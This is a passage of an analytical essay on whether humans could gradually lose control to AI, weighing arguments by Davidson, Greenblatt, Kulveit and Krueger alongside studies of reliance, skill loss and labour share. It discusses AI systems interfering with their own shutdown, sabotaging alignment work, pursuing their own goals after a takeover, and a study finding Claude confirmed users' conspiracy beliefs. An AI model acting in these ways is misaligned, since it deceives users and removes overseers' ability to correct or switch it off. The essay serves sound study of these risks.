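He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but some will still own companies and machines. If AI systems aren't paid wages, all income goes to these owners. If they are, competition may push their wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more chips and run more copies. If AI systems still earned a lot, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people. Owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, since AI systems could invest for them.

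An economic model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) partly supports this. Once AI can do every essential task, growth depends mainly on physical capital such as chips and robots. Income from human work and income from AI services both shrink towards zero relative to income from that capital, so ownership matters most. But the model allows AI systems to own some of the capital and accumulate more alongside humans. Davidson doesn't see why competition would lead to that, since an owner can let an AI system make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the profits.

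Davidson expects AI systems to produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still decide what sells. Some would get hooked on things that harmed them, as they do now. He expects those people to visibly lose status and influence, and others to copy the people who were flourishing.

He accepts that governments may neglect citizens they no longer need, but he can't see how the people at the top would lose out too. He argues that a few countries and companies will probably lead in AI, with perhaps dozens of people controlling them. Each of those people could ask a superintelligent adviser whether current policies would lead to disaster. At worst, they could stay in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take charge of whatever the systems had won.

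Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end in extreme power concentration. He guesses that everyone losing control despite technical alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no calculation, and a tenth of a large risk can still be worth worrying about. If extreme power concentration had a 20% chance, for example, a tenth of that would be 2%. When a co-author of the original paper objected that his standard was too high, Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

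### Asking AI for a warning

Greenblatt made a similar case in an online discussion with Jan Kulveit and David Krueger, two of the paper's co-authors. Before changing how a company or government worked, people could ask an AI system what would happen. If it predicted that all humans would lose power, they would do something else. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their own power, so they might do this out of self-interest alone. Greenblatt doesn't consider the argument conclusive, and he allows that problems people can solve only by cooperating might be an exception.

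Kulveit raised the question of who would be asking the AI for help. He imagined an honest AI system that confirms its user is losing power and says that only a massive reform of government would help. The system then declines to explain how to bring this about, because destabilising the government is illegal, and offers mental-health advice instead. The example is partly a joke, but it shows how an AI system can faithfully serve someone other than the person using it.

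People also ignore good advice. Governments have had clear warnings about climate change for decades, and leaders often appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. But a leader who learned he was about to lose his position would have a much stronger reason to listen. Honest advice would probably protect people best against losses that were personal, imminent and avoidable without anyone else's help. Davidson himself finds it more plausible that advisers would fail to warn people enough about relative disempowerment than about everyone's death.

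Krueger thinks some leaders would understand the warning and go ahead anyway. They might accept a deal in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years, and then their AI systems take over and pursue their own goals. Leaders who refused such deals could fall behind those who accepted. Davidson replied that this sounds like misalignment, because a leader could hand his affairs to a faithful AI system that would keep pursuing his interests. That seems right if faithful systems compete as well as unfaithful ones, which Krueger doubts.

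Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. Companies might know how to build truthful AI but not sell it, because customers preferred flattery and truthful systems made the companies look bad. Governments might want systems that justified whatever they were doing. Eventually even the companies' owners might have no honest adviser to warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected. But AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and that truthfulness might carry over to things they can't. A company could also keep an honest model for its own use.

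### Whose wishes would AI follow?

Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit agrees that gradual disempowerment wouldn't happen if it means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want after learning more and thinking harder. But the word more often describes a system that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts among the developer's wishes tolerably well. He thinks people could gradually lose control to such systems without a few people ending up in charge. Davidson disagrees even under this second definition.

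Kulveit expects institutions' AI systems to serve the institution rather than whoever runs it. He thinks people already behave roughly this way. A prime minister or chief executive has some freedom, but uses much of it to keep the state strong or make the company grow. He sees a dilemma for the US government, where officials may end up approving decisions they don't really make if AI systems serve the government as an institution, but the republic becomes a dictatorship if they serve the president personally. Both citizens and the rest of the state would resist a dictatorship.

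Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' goals, and why systems that served the state wouldn't pursue its official aims, which include protecting its people. Both questions are fair, but the answer to the first depends on who has the authority to change the goals. Letting any official change them would invite a coup, while requiring many rival officials to agree might leave a bad goal in place for years.

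### Figureheads and property

Formal power doesn't always bring real power. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has little say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Kulveit thinks the human owners of automated companies could end up in the same position.

One reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually. The English executed Charles I, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and the French executed Louis XVI, after which British kings had good reason to give up power peacefully. If AI followed this pattern, the result would look more like a takeover. The same reader thought persuasion also mattered, because most of the best writers were commoners who argued for giving the people more power, and some aristocrats came to agree. AI systems might persuade people in a similar way. But few royalists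 were as witty as Voltaire, so the court of Louis XVI put up with him, whereas people who wanted humans to stay in charge could also have AI write for them.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the ministers who ruled in the king's name had ambitions of their own, which AI systems that faithfully served their owners would not have. Owners would become figureheads only if the systems followed something other than their owners' wishes, such as a company's charter, or if the owners stopped understanding what they were approving.

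People also disagree about whether human ownership would last. Kulveit cites Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* to argue that it would be hard to own a representative share of an economy changing so radically. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada also had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. But AI systems would face the same restrictions, so the restrictions are mainly a reason to expect wealth to go to well-connected humans.

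Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. Davidson points out that this is already true and asks what would change. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People who lived entirely on investments or state payments would be in the pensioner's position.

One response is to act while people still have some leverage. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI models before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Davidson suggests the state could use AI taxes to give everyone investments, and require people by law to spend only the returns. To provide 170 a year at a return of 5%, the investments would need to be worth 3,400 in total. That is more than three years' output in the earlier example economy, which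 produces 1,000 a year, so it would probably take a long time to build up. But once people owned the investments, a hostile government would have to confiscate them, which is harder than quietly failing to raise a benefit.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for corporations run by AI, answers worries about disempowerment by saying that humans will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They probably will, but Kulveit argues that voting may stop having much effect, so humans could keep the right to vote and still be disempowered.

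### Two teams, one of which keeps its humans in charge

Krueger used a simple model to explain why competition might defeat even people who wanted to keep control. Two teams, A and B, each consist of some humans and their AI:

1. Both teams start the week with their humans in charge.
2. Team A's humans tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week.
3. Team B's humans ask for the same, but on condition that they are sure to stay in charge.
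4. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives.

Krueger predicts that team A will survive, but without its humans in power. If the condition puts team B at any disadvantage, team B loses, because team A's AI can do everything team B's can and more. But the model doesn't show how large the disadvantage is. The result is so stark because the last rule would eliminate a team that was weaker by even a hundredth of one per cent.

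Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive. Companies and countries that fall slightly behind their rivals usually survive. The table uses invented figures to show team B's share of the teams' combined resources if they begin with equal resources, team A grows by 30% a year, and neither disappears.

| Cost of keeping team B's humans in charge | Team B's share after 50 years | After 100 years |
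|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| A single loss of 10% of its resources | 47% | 47% |
| Growth of 29% a year instead of 30% | 40% | 32% |
| Growth of 25% a year instead of 30% | 12% | 2% |

If team B pays once, its humans permanently keep nearly half of everything. If it pays every year, its humans eventually lose most of their influence, though this might take a century. Even in the last row, team B would be about 70,000 times richer after 50 years than at the start. Its humans would then be disempowered relative to the richer team but not in absolute terms, as long as that team left them alone.

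If being in charge means that humans have to approve important decisions, team B's disadvantage recurs and could be very large. Krueger thinks that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, it will be suicidal for an organisation to wait hours or weeks for people to decide. But if humans need only decide how to use what the AI gains, team B's AI can compete exactly as team A's does and defer to them later. It would also have to keep them alive, but Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of world output today, and the share would be smaller in a much larger economy.

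The cheaper arrangement works only if the humans can trust their AI for the whole contest. Krueger imagines an aligned system offering to build a successor that will make its owner win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. He expects some people to accept. If they accepted seven such offers and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9^7, or about 48%. More careful people would have to check each new system thoroughly, which may stay expensive even when the systems are aligned. The need for these checks is the best reason to think the cost would recur, though aligned AI could help with the checking and might make it cheap.

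Greenblatt also worked out a version in which nobody has yet solved alignment. Team B starts somewhere between three months behind team A and three months ahead, with every position equally likely. It spends one month on safety, which has a 50% chance of working, so it has to begin more than a month ahead to win:

(2/6) × (1/2) = 1/6

Without the delay, it would have won half the time. Greenblatt accepts that this is a serious loss, but he blames it on unsolved alignment and team A's indifference, and wouldn't call it gradual disempowerment.

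The two teams could also agree that both would keep their humans in charge. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and another co-author of the original paper, argued that competition could become a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned. But he has also written that he isn't certain, and that it depends on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Superhuman diplomats might end an arms race, or they might make binding threats before their rivals could. The side with the weaker diplomats might also refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trick.

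Davidson describes another obstacle to an agreement. Before one country's AI could vouch for another's, it might have to inspect all of that AI's code and training data. The other country would refuse, because the inspecting AI might leak its secrets. But a small group of leaders who deal with one another repeatedly is more likely to cooperate than two teams that meet once, and the week-long model doesn't include repeated dealings.

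### AI that people can switch off

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes eight ways people might permanently lose control even if they could always switch their AI systems off. A "shutdownable" system stops when the people it works for ask it to, and doesn't try to prevent them from asking. This is a weaker assumption than full alignment, although the post also assumes that systems mostly do what those people want. The post came out of a research programme in which Kulveit, Krueger and Duvenaud were among the writer's mentors.

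Several of the paths start with the people who hold the switch. There may be very few of them, which is another form of power concentration. They might also give up the switch because they believe AI systems have moral rights, or because they have grown attached to the systems. A dictator might trust an AI successor more than any human heir. Members of a company's board might remove the switch for fear that hackers or fellow members would use it at the wrong moment.

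Law and culture could have the same effect. A legislature might forbid people to shut AI systems down without good reason, and systems that strictly obeyed the law would then refuse to shut down. Culture made mostly by AI could persuade people that switching AI off was wrong.

People might also keep an off switch for AI but never dare to use it. If AI ran farms, hospitals and power grids, turning it off could kill millions. A company that turned its AI off, even briefly, might lose customers to one that didn't. Each company would do best if it kept its AI on while all the others turned theirs off, so they would have to act together.

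Two further dangers are that someone builds power-seeking AI despite knowing how to avoid it, and that systems that happen to interfere with their own shutdown last longer and spread. Both are worth worrying about, but neither counts against Davidson's argument, which assumes that AI serves its owners. In these cases it doesn't.

The path through dependence is the most persuasive, because people already rely on many things that they could switch off in theory but not in practice. But if the AI running the food supply were fully aligned, people who couldn't safely turn it off could still tell it to do something differently, or to train humans to take over. GideonF therefore makes a good case that an off switch isn't enough, but a weaker case that people would lose control of systems that followed new instructions as readily as old ones.

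### Is this really power concentration?

If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment under aligned AI mostly leads to rule by a few people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a fully aligned system capable of dominating humanity would carry out its controllers' goals, even thoughtless or malicious ones, and that plausibly nobody can be trusted with so much power. Solving alignment could therefore make rule by a few more likely, because it would remove the chance that the system would disobey.

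But Davidson distinguishes gradual disempowerment from a coup, because nobody has to seek power illegitimately. The people who own AI systems can gain power just by letting markets, elections and culture work as usual while everyone else becomes less important. The two routes would also need different safeguards. Military robots that refused illegal orders could stop a coup, but not a legal concentration of wealth.

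Whether a few owners keep control or nobody does would make little difference to most people, but it matters more for whether the outcome is permanent. A small group could change their minds, quarrel or share their power, while an economy that nobody controls might have no way of changing course. The claim that the outcome is an existential catastrophe therefore needs more support if some humans keep control.

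The mildest kinds of misalignment fall between the two views. Davidson thinks the idea of gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI systems don't seek power but aren't quite faithful. They might do well on work that people can check and neglect people's interests elsewhere. He doubts this would last, because people could set millions of fast AI researchers to work on the problem. Systems that were faithful enough to help would make their successors more faithful, while a system that deliberately sabotaged the work would already be the kind that might attempt a takeover. Mild misalignment could last if the remaining problem was very hard, or if few people wanted to pay to fix it.

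### Evidence that would favour each side

Better evidence in this dispute would come from cases where human owners or officials wanted one thing and competition rewarded another. Falling wages wouldn't settle it, since both sides expect them, and neither would an increase in AI-made films or AI-drafted laws.

| What to watch | Would favour Davidson and Greenblatt | Would favour Kulveit and Krueger |
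|---|---|---|
| Companies that keep humans in charge | They lose a little ground once, then keep up | They fall further behind every year |
| Ownership of capital | AI systems own almost none | AI systems or AI-run companies own a growing share |
| Honest AI advisers | Leaders can get them, and change course when warned | Companies stop offering them, or leaders ignore them |
| AI in government | Elected officials can change its goals | Officials approve decisions they can't explain or alter |
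| Rival countries with very capable AI | They reach agreements that each can check | They fail to agree even when both would gain |

The share of capital that AI systems own is the easiest of these to measure, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* includes it as a variable. But it could be misleading, because humans might legally own everything without making any of the decisions. Shareholders of a largely automated company could test their control more directly by ordering it to do something less profitable, such as selling farmland back to farmers. If the company obeyed and stayed in business, that would be good evidence for Davidson's view. If it obeyed and a less scrupulous rival soon replaced it, Krueger's model would look much more realistic.

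## Would people notice the loss of control and reverse it?

Shareholders could test their control of an automated company by giving it an unwelcome order. Most people will never get such a clear test, so they would have to notice from other signs that they were losing influence and act while they still could.

### The argument for waiting

A gradual loss of control might give people hundreds of chances to prevent it, whereas a sudden takeover would give them only one. The first companies and governments to hand important decisions to AI will probably make embarrassing mistakes, and others can learn from these while the damage is small. Rules based on experience should also be better than rules based on guesses, and less likely to block useful things. Honest AI advisers might give people extra warning.

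Societies have sometimes responded in time. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases then common in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and they later phased CFCs out almost entirely. They have done much worse with climate change, but they have not lost the ability to act on it.

Waiting is safe only if:

time to notice + time to respond < time until people lose the means to respond

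Suppose people take 10 years to notice a problem and another 15 to fix it. Waiting until they notice it works only if they keep the means to fix it for all 25 years. CFCs damaged the ozone layer without making anyone less able to ban CFCs. A loss of control is more dangerous because it could take away people's means of fixing it.

### Conflict and resistance

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks writers on gradual scenarios underestimate how people would respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Their accounts contain little about strikes, revolts or political movements that might slow or reverse the process, so people seem to watch passively as they lose control.

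He thinks history makes this unlikely. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. AI might similarly divide a society between people who depend on it for their living and people who have lost work or independence because of it. Many of those losing work now are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Countries will also respond differently, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. A uniform worldwide slide therefore seems unlikely to him.

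People respond to what they believe is happening, even when they are wrong. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. People who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if bad management was the real cause. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before anyone builds that AI, so predicting disempowerment might prevent it.

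The criticism is good, though slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss corrective feedback but expect it to weaken as institutions need people less. Conflict also doesn't guarantee that people regain control. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and manufacturers kept using the looms.

Jedlička accepts much of this. He notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and warns that societies have corrected themselves in the past but may not once AI is cleverer than people. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. So he gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose control smoothly, but weaker ones for expecting them to regain it.

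### How dependence could remove the means of resistance

People may become unable to resist before they see a reason to. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how this could happen inside a government. Visible crises take up money and attention, so experts who study slower problems move to emergency work or leave. Officials let AI make more decisions because it is faster, so they get less practice themselves. People still vote and approve budgets, but eventually nobody in the government knows enough to challenge the AI's recommendations.

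In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a procedure for contesting AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures deserve little weight, because they follow from his assumptions, not from observations of any government. The mechanism is more believable. A tax office that had used AI for twenty years might have no one left who could run it without AI, even if every taxpayer wanted a change.

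In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not regain control. AI systems that held power would have to agree to give it back. People might have lost the skills to take over from them. And removing AI from thousands of connected decisions could be very expensive and complicated. Unlike the first reason, the last two would apply even if the systems were obedient.

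People might also get no clear warning, because they could grow richer while losing influence. Boudreaux says losing control could even feel like a relief.

### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to make such losses measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group that gets its way whenever all its members agree, and it is *minimal* if it needs every member to do so. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

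Suppose a council of five decides by majority vote. Any three councillors are enough to pass a proposal, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. The council then gives an AI system a veto, perhaps to stop illegal or unaffordable proposals.

| Rule for passing a proposal | Minimal decisive coalitions | Coalitions that include the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the councillors | 10, each of 3 people | None |
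| A majority of the councillors and the AI | 10, each of 3 people and the AI | All 10 |
| The AI alone | 1, the AI by itself | The only one |

The veto doesn't change the number of minimal coalitions, and the AI still needs three councillors to pass anything. But the councillors can no longer pass anything without the AI, even if all five agree. This matters most if they come to regret the veto, because the AI can block any proposal to abolish it unless a court or a national parliament can overrule the AI.

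A veto is one form of what Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain a formal role in decisions. People can also lose influence through human disenfranchisement, for example when a council replaces some of its members with software. In agenda control, AI has no vote but decides which options people see, or in what order.

Agenda control can be surprisingly powerful. Suppose three people rank three plans as follows:

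- Ana prefers A to B, and B to C.
- Ben prefers B to C, and C to A.
- Cleo prefers C to A, and A to B.

Suppose three people are choosing among plans A, B and C by majority vote, two plans at a time. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. If an AI system has them vote on A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, the final winner is A, and if they start with A and C, it is B. The AI can therefore decide which plan wins by choosing the order of the votes, and someone who checked only who voted would see nothing wrong.

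The model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. That need not mean AI is in charge. A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, which is the whole jury, and a dictatorship also has only one, which is the dictator. Who belongs to the coalition therefore matters more than how many coalitions there are.

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people overrule AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision they hand over. The first is hard to interpret, because if doctors never overrule a system, they might have stopped paying attention, or the system might be right. A hospital could find out by occasionally giving doctors a simulated case with a recommendation it knows is wrong and seeing who objects.

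### Workers' share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates. The full year is on track to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Profits have been growing much faster than pay, though workers aren't necessarily earning less.

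A separate official measure of the labor share, which includes an estimate of self-employed people's earnings from their work, fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said this share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started falling in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026).

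The decline in US workers' share of GDP began two decades before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have started it. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, mentions older forms of automation, globalisation and weaker unions as possible causes. AI may now be adding to the decline, but the overall figures can't show by how much.

The separate measure has fallen by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points in 25 years. At that pace, it would reach 10%, the level in the earlier example of relative disempowerment, in another 90 to 150 years. AI could make it fall much faster. But even a very low share would not show that people had lost control, since they might own the machines or control the government that taxed them.

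### Personal reliance on AI

Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with the company's AI model, Claude, from December 2025. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, describes people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

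One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into judging the project as if she cared less about nature than she does. Or she might ask it to write her public comment and send something that doesn't express her view.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm, because a conversation rarely shows what someone truly values or does next. They counted harm as having happened only when they saw signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

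| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Even a low rate can affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

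Some of the findings suggest that people may not notice a loss of control, or may notice too late. Most users who seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, went on believing them. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment. Some users had regrets only after they had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

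The measurements are rough. Another AI model rated the conversations on a four-step scale from none to severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's. This is a loose standard, because a model that always rated moderate cases as severe would meet it. But the researchers also could not see harm that users never mentioned. Conversations rated moderate or severe became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers found this only among conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, and the kinds of users who did so may have changed over time.

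Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a model of how reliance could grow without feeling like a loss. Someone asks an AI system for driving directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later she can't work out the route alone. If *r* is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, then after each use it becomes:

(1 − *d*)*r* + *c*(1 − *r*)

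Here *d* is how quickly reliance fades and *c* is how strongly the advice encourages it. If *d* is 5% and *c* is 10%, reliance rises from zero to 54% after ten uses and levels off at 67%. An adviser rewarded for approval may have reason to encourage reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, such an adviser does best by simply answering questions if a session has 15 rounds, but by building up reliance if it has 16.

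The model leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own. Relying on directions is mostly harmless, and Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless someone needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Neither paper shows that a society can't govern itself. People have always had false beliefs and followed bad advice, and nobody knows whether those who use AI now do so more often than they otherwise would.

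### Skills after the AI is gone

People can take back a task only if somebody still knows how to do it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reviews several studies of people who lost access to a tool they had been using. Students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had never had it. Experienced doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths in the bowel had a 21% lower detection rate once it was gone.

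The details are more encouraging than the headline figures. Students whose version of GPT-4 gave hints but not answers did no worse than students without AI, so the harm depended on how they used it. The study of doctors involved only 19 and compared their results before and after AI was introduced, so something other than AI might explain the difference. Both studies measured performance soon after the AI was removed, so neither shows how quickly people could recover with practice.

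Park and colleagues built a model to examine recovery. Let *H* be human skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Skill then changes at the rate:

*a*(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*

The first part is learning, which happens at speed *a* and requires both practice and some existing skill, and the second is forgetting, which happens at speed *b*. Learning almost stops when skill is close to zero, so Park and colleagues conclude that people could hardly recover even if the AI were gone.

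Their equation supports a milder conclusion, that recovery would be slow at first but would then speed up. If people stopped using AI completely, their skill would take about 4.6/*a* units of time to rise from zero to half its maximum, only about twice as long as it would take to go from half to 90%. How slow recovery would be depends on *a*. Park and colleagues give a range for *a* based on school mathematics scores, and the highest value is almost five times the lowest.

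A whole society losing a skill would be worse than one person losing it, because a doctor who is out of practice can learn from colleagues who aren't. In a model described by MIT, very accurate AI discourages people from learning for themselves, which erodes the knowledge they share, possibly past a tipping point. But even shared knowledge can be recovered. American nuclear weapons engineers forgot how to make a material called Fogbank and needed several years and tens of millions of dollars to work it out again. They succeeded partly because they had kept their other skills.

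### Signs of resistance

People are already resisting AI in some places. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. In September, New York City had banned students in elementary and middle schools from using generative AI, and Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

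Hollywood writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička also mentions hunger strikes against AI companies and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. He thinks current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading but could grow if people connected them with other grievances, such as surveillance.

This is good evidence that people will not just watch these changes happen. They noticed changes they disliked and opposed them by ordinary means. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, the voters were still a decisive coalition with no AI in it. School bans might also help preserve skills that people would need later.

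Opposition to data centres is weaker evidence that people would resist a gradual loss of control. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). A company that fixed those problems, or built somewhere else, could still replace the same number of workers and officials. An AI system that decides which proposals reach a town's council would also be harder to notice than a data centre on the edge of town.

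Still, resistance could protect human control even if people had other reasons for it. A town that rejects a data centre because of its water bill slows the growth of AI as much as a town that rejects one for fear of disempowerment. But many places would have to resist at once, or the companies would move.

### Why these figures can't show that a loss is permanent

Workers' share of income, distorted beliefs and exam scores describe people's situation at a particular time, but don't show whether people could change it. Sienicki and Sienicki separate how much influence people have now from the probability that they will keep it or get it back. In 1942 the people of occupied Norway had almost no say in how the country was run, but they governed themselves again three years later. By contrast, a rich population with free elections might be unable to take charge of an automated state if it had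 lost the skills and institutions to do so.

Organisations could test directly whether people can take decisions back from AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend such checks, and recommend that organisations keep the expertise needed to restore human decision-making. A hospital could work without AI for a week each year, or a finance ministry could have its officials draft a budget without it. If the budget took them a month in the first year and six months a decade later, that would be much better evidence that people were losing the ability to take back control than a fall in workers' share of income would be.

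Such drills would still leave part of the danger untested, because everyone involved would have agreed to them. Officials who could manage without AI for a month might not be able to give it up permanently if rival countries kept using it or the AI's owners sued to stop them.

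## Could a totalitarian regime last indefinitely?

Officials in a democracy can hold a drill to find out whether they could manage without AI. Totalitarian rulers would have no reason to allow such a drill, so their subjects might have to wait for the regime to weaken. Most of the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century fell or softened within a lifetime. Whether a future regime would do the same depends on what weakened the earlier ones and whether AI could remove those causes.

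### How earlier regimes ended

Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and fell to foreign armies. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan sees little sign that the regime would have collapsed otherwise, because Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and he, not his generals, wanted such an aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao took fewer risks abroad and ruled until they died.

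Their successors softened both regimes. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and let people criticise Stalin, which demoralised loyal communists. As its leaders aged, the party had more trouble finding a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over, and in 1985 it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. He lost control of his moderate reforms. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later. In China, Deng Xiaoping abandoned much of Mao's system soon after Mao's death in 1976, although the Communist Party kept power.

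Caplan doesn't think these systems changed because they were unworkable. They were very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. But economic failure mattered indirectly, because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. Popular revolt mattered too, though the crowds of 1989 succeeded partly because Gorbachev wouldn't send troops against them.

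These are very few cases, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. There is more evidence about dictatorships in general. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases. Good Authority, a political science website, adds that coups occurred in 6% of the years when a leader died in office, compared with 32% of the years when one left another way.

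This is mostly consistent with Caplan's emphasis on succession. A leader's death seldom ends a regime, but it can change how the regime treats people. Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, so a study of regime survival would count both regimes as survivors, even though life under them changed enormously. North Korea, however, has remained totalitarian through two father-to-son successions in the Kim family.

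### Caplan's case for a longer-lasting world regime

Caplan thinks past totalitarian rulers faced a dilemma. If they let officials deal with freer countries, future leaders might stop believing in the system. If they cut the country off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, it would fall behind until its neighbours could overthrow the regime at little risk.

A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. It would have no foreign enemies, and its officials would have no better country to compare it with. It could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might make it more secure, because rulers who forbid all change don't have to work out which changes are dangerous. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states that divided the world among themselves, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than the totalitarian regimes of the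 twentieth century, though one of them might break up and produce a freer country.

The rulers would still need loyal successors. Caplan doubted that better surveillance of the public would help much, because the Soviet Union had kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought secret sceptics within the party were the greater threat to the regime. He worried more about brain scans that could expose these sceptics, genetic engineering that could make people obedient, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive.

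He put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years *and* last for a thousand years or more at 5%. He also gave estimates that depend on how the world develops:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
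| The number of independent countries doesn't fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that these figures involve guesswork, and they don't quite fit the rest of his chapter. If a single world state would bring a 25% risk, an overall risk of 5% implies at most a 20% chance of such a state (20% × 25% = 5%). Yet he writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If he thought it 60% likely, his overall figure should be at least 15%.

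The estimate by 80,000 Hours is lower partly because it covers only about a century. It multiplies the 5% chance of success mentioned earlier by a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible and a 25% chance that someone then tries to achieve it, which gives about 0.3%. If that risk stayed the same for ten centuries, the total would be about 3%, not far from Caplan's figure. The two estimates describe slightly different outcomes, though, because a regime that lasts a thousand years need not be permanent.

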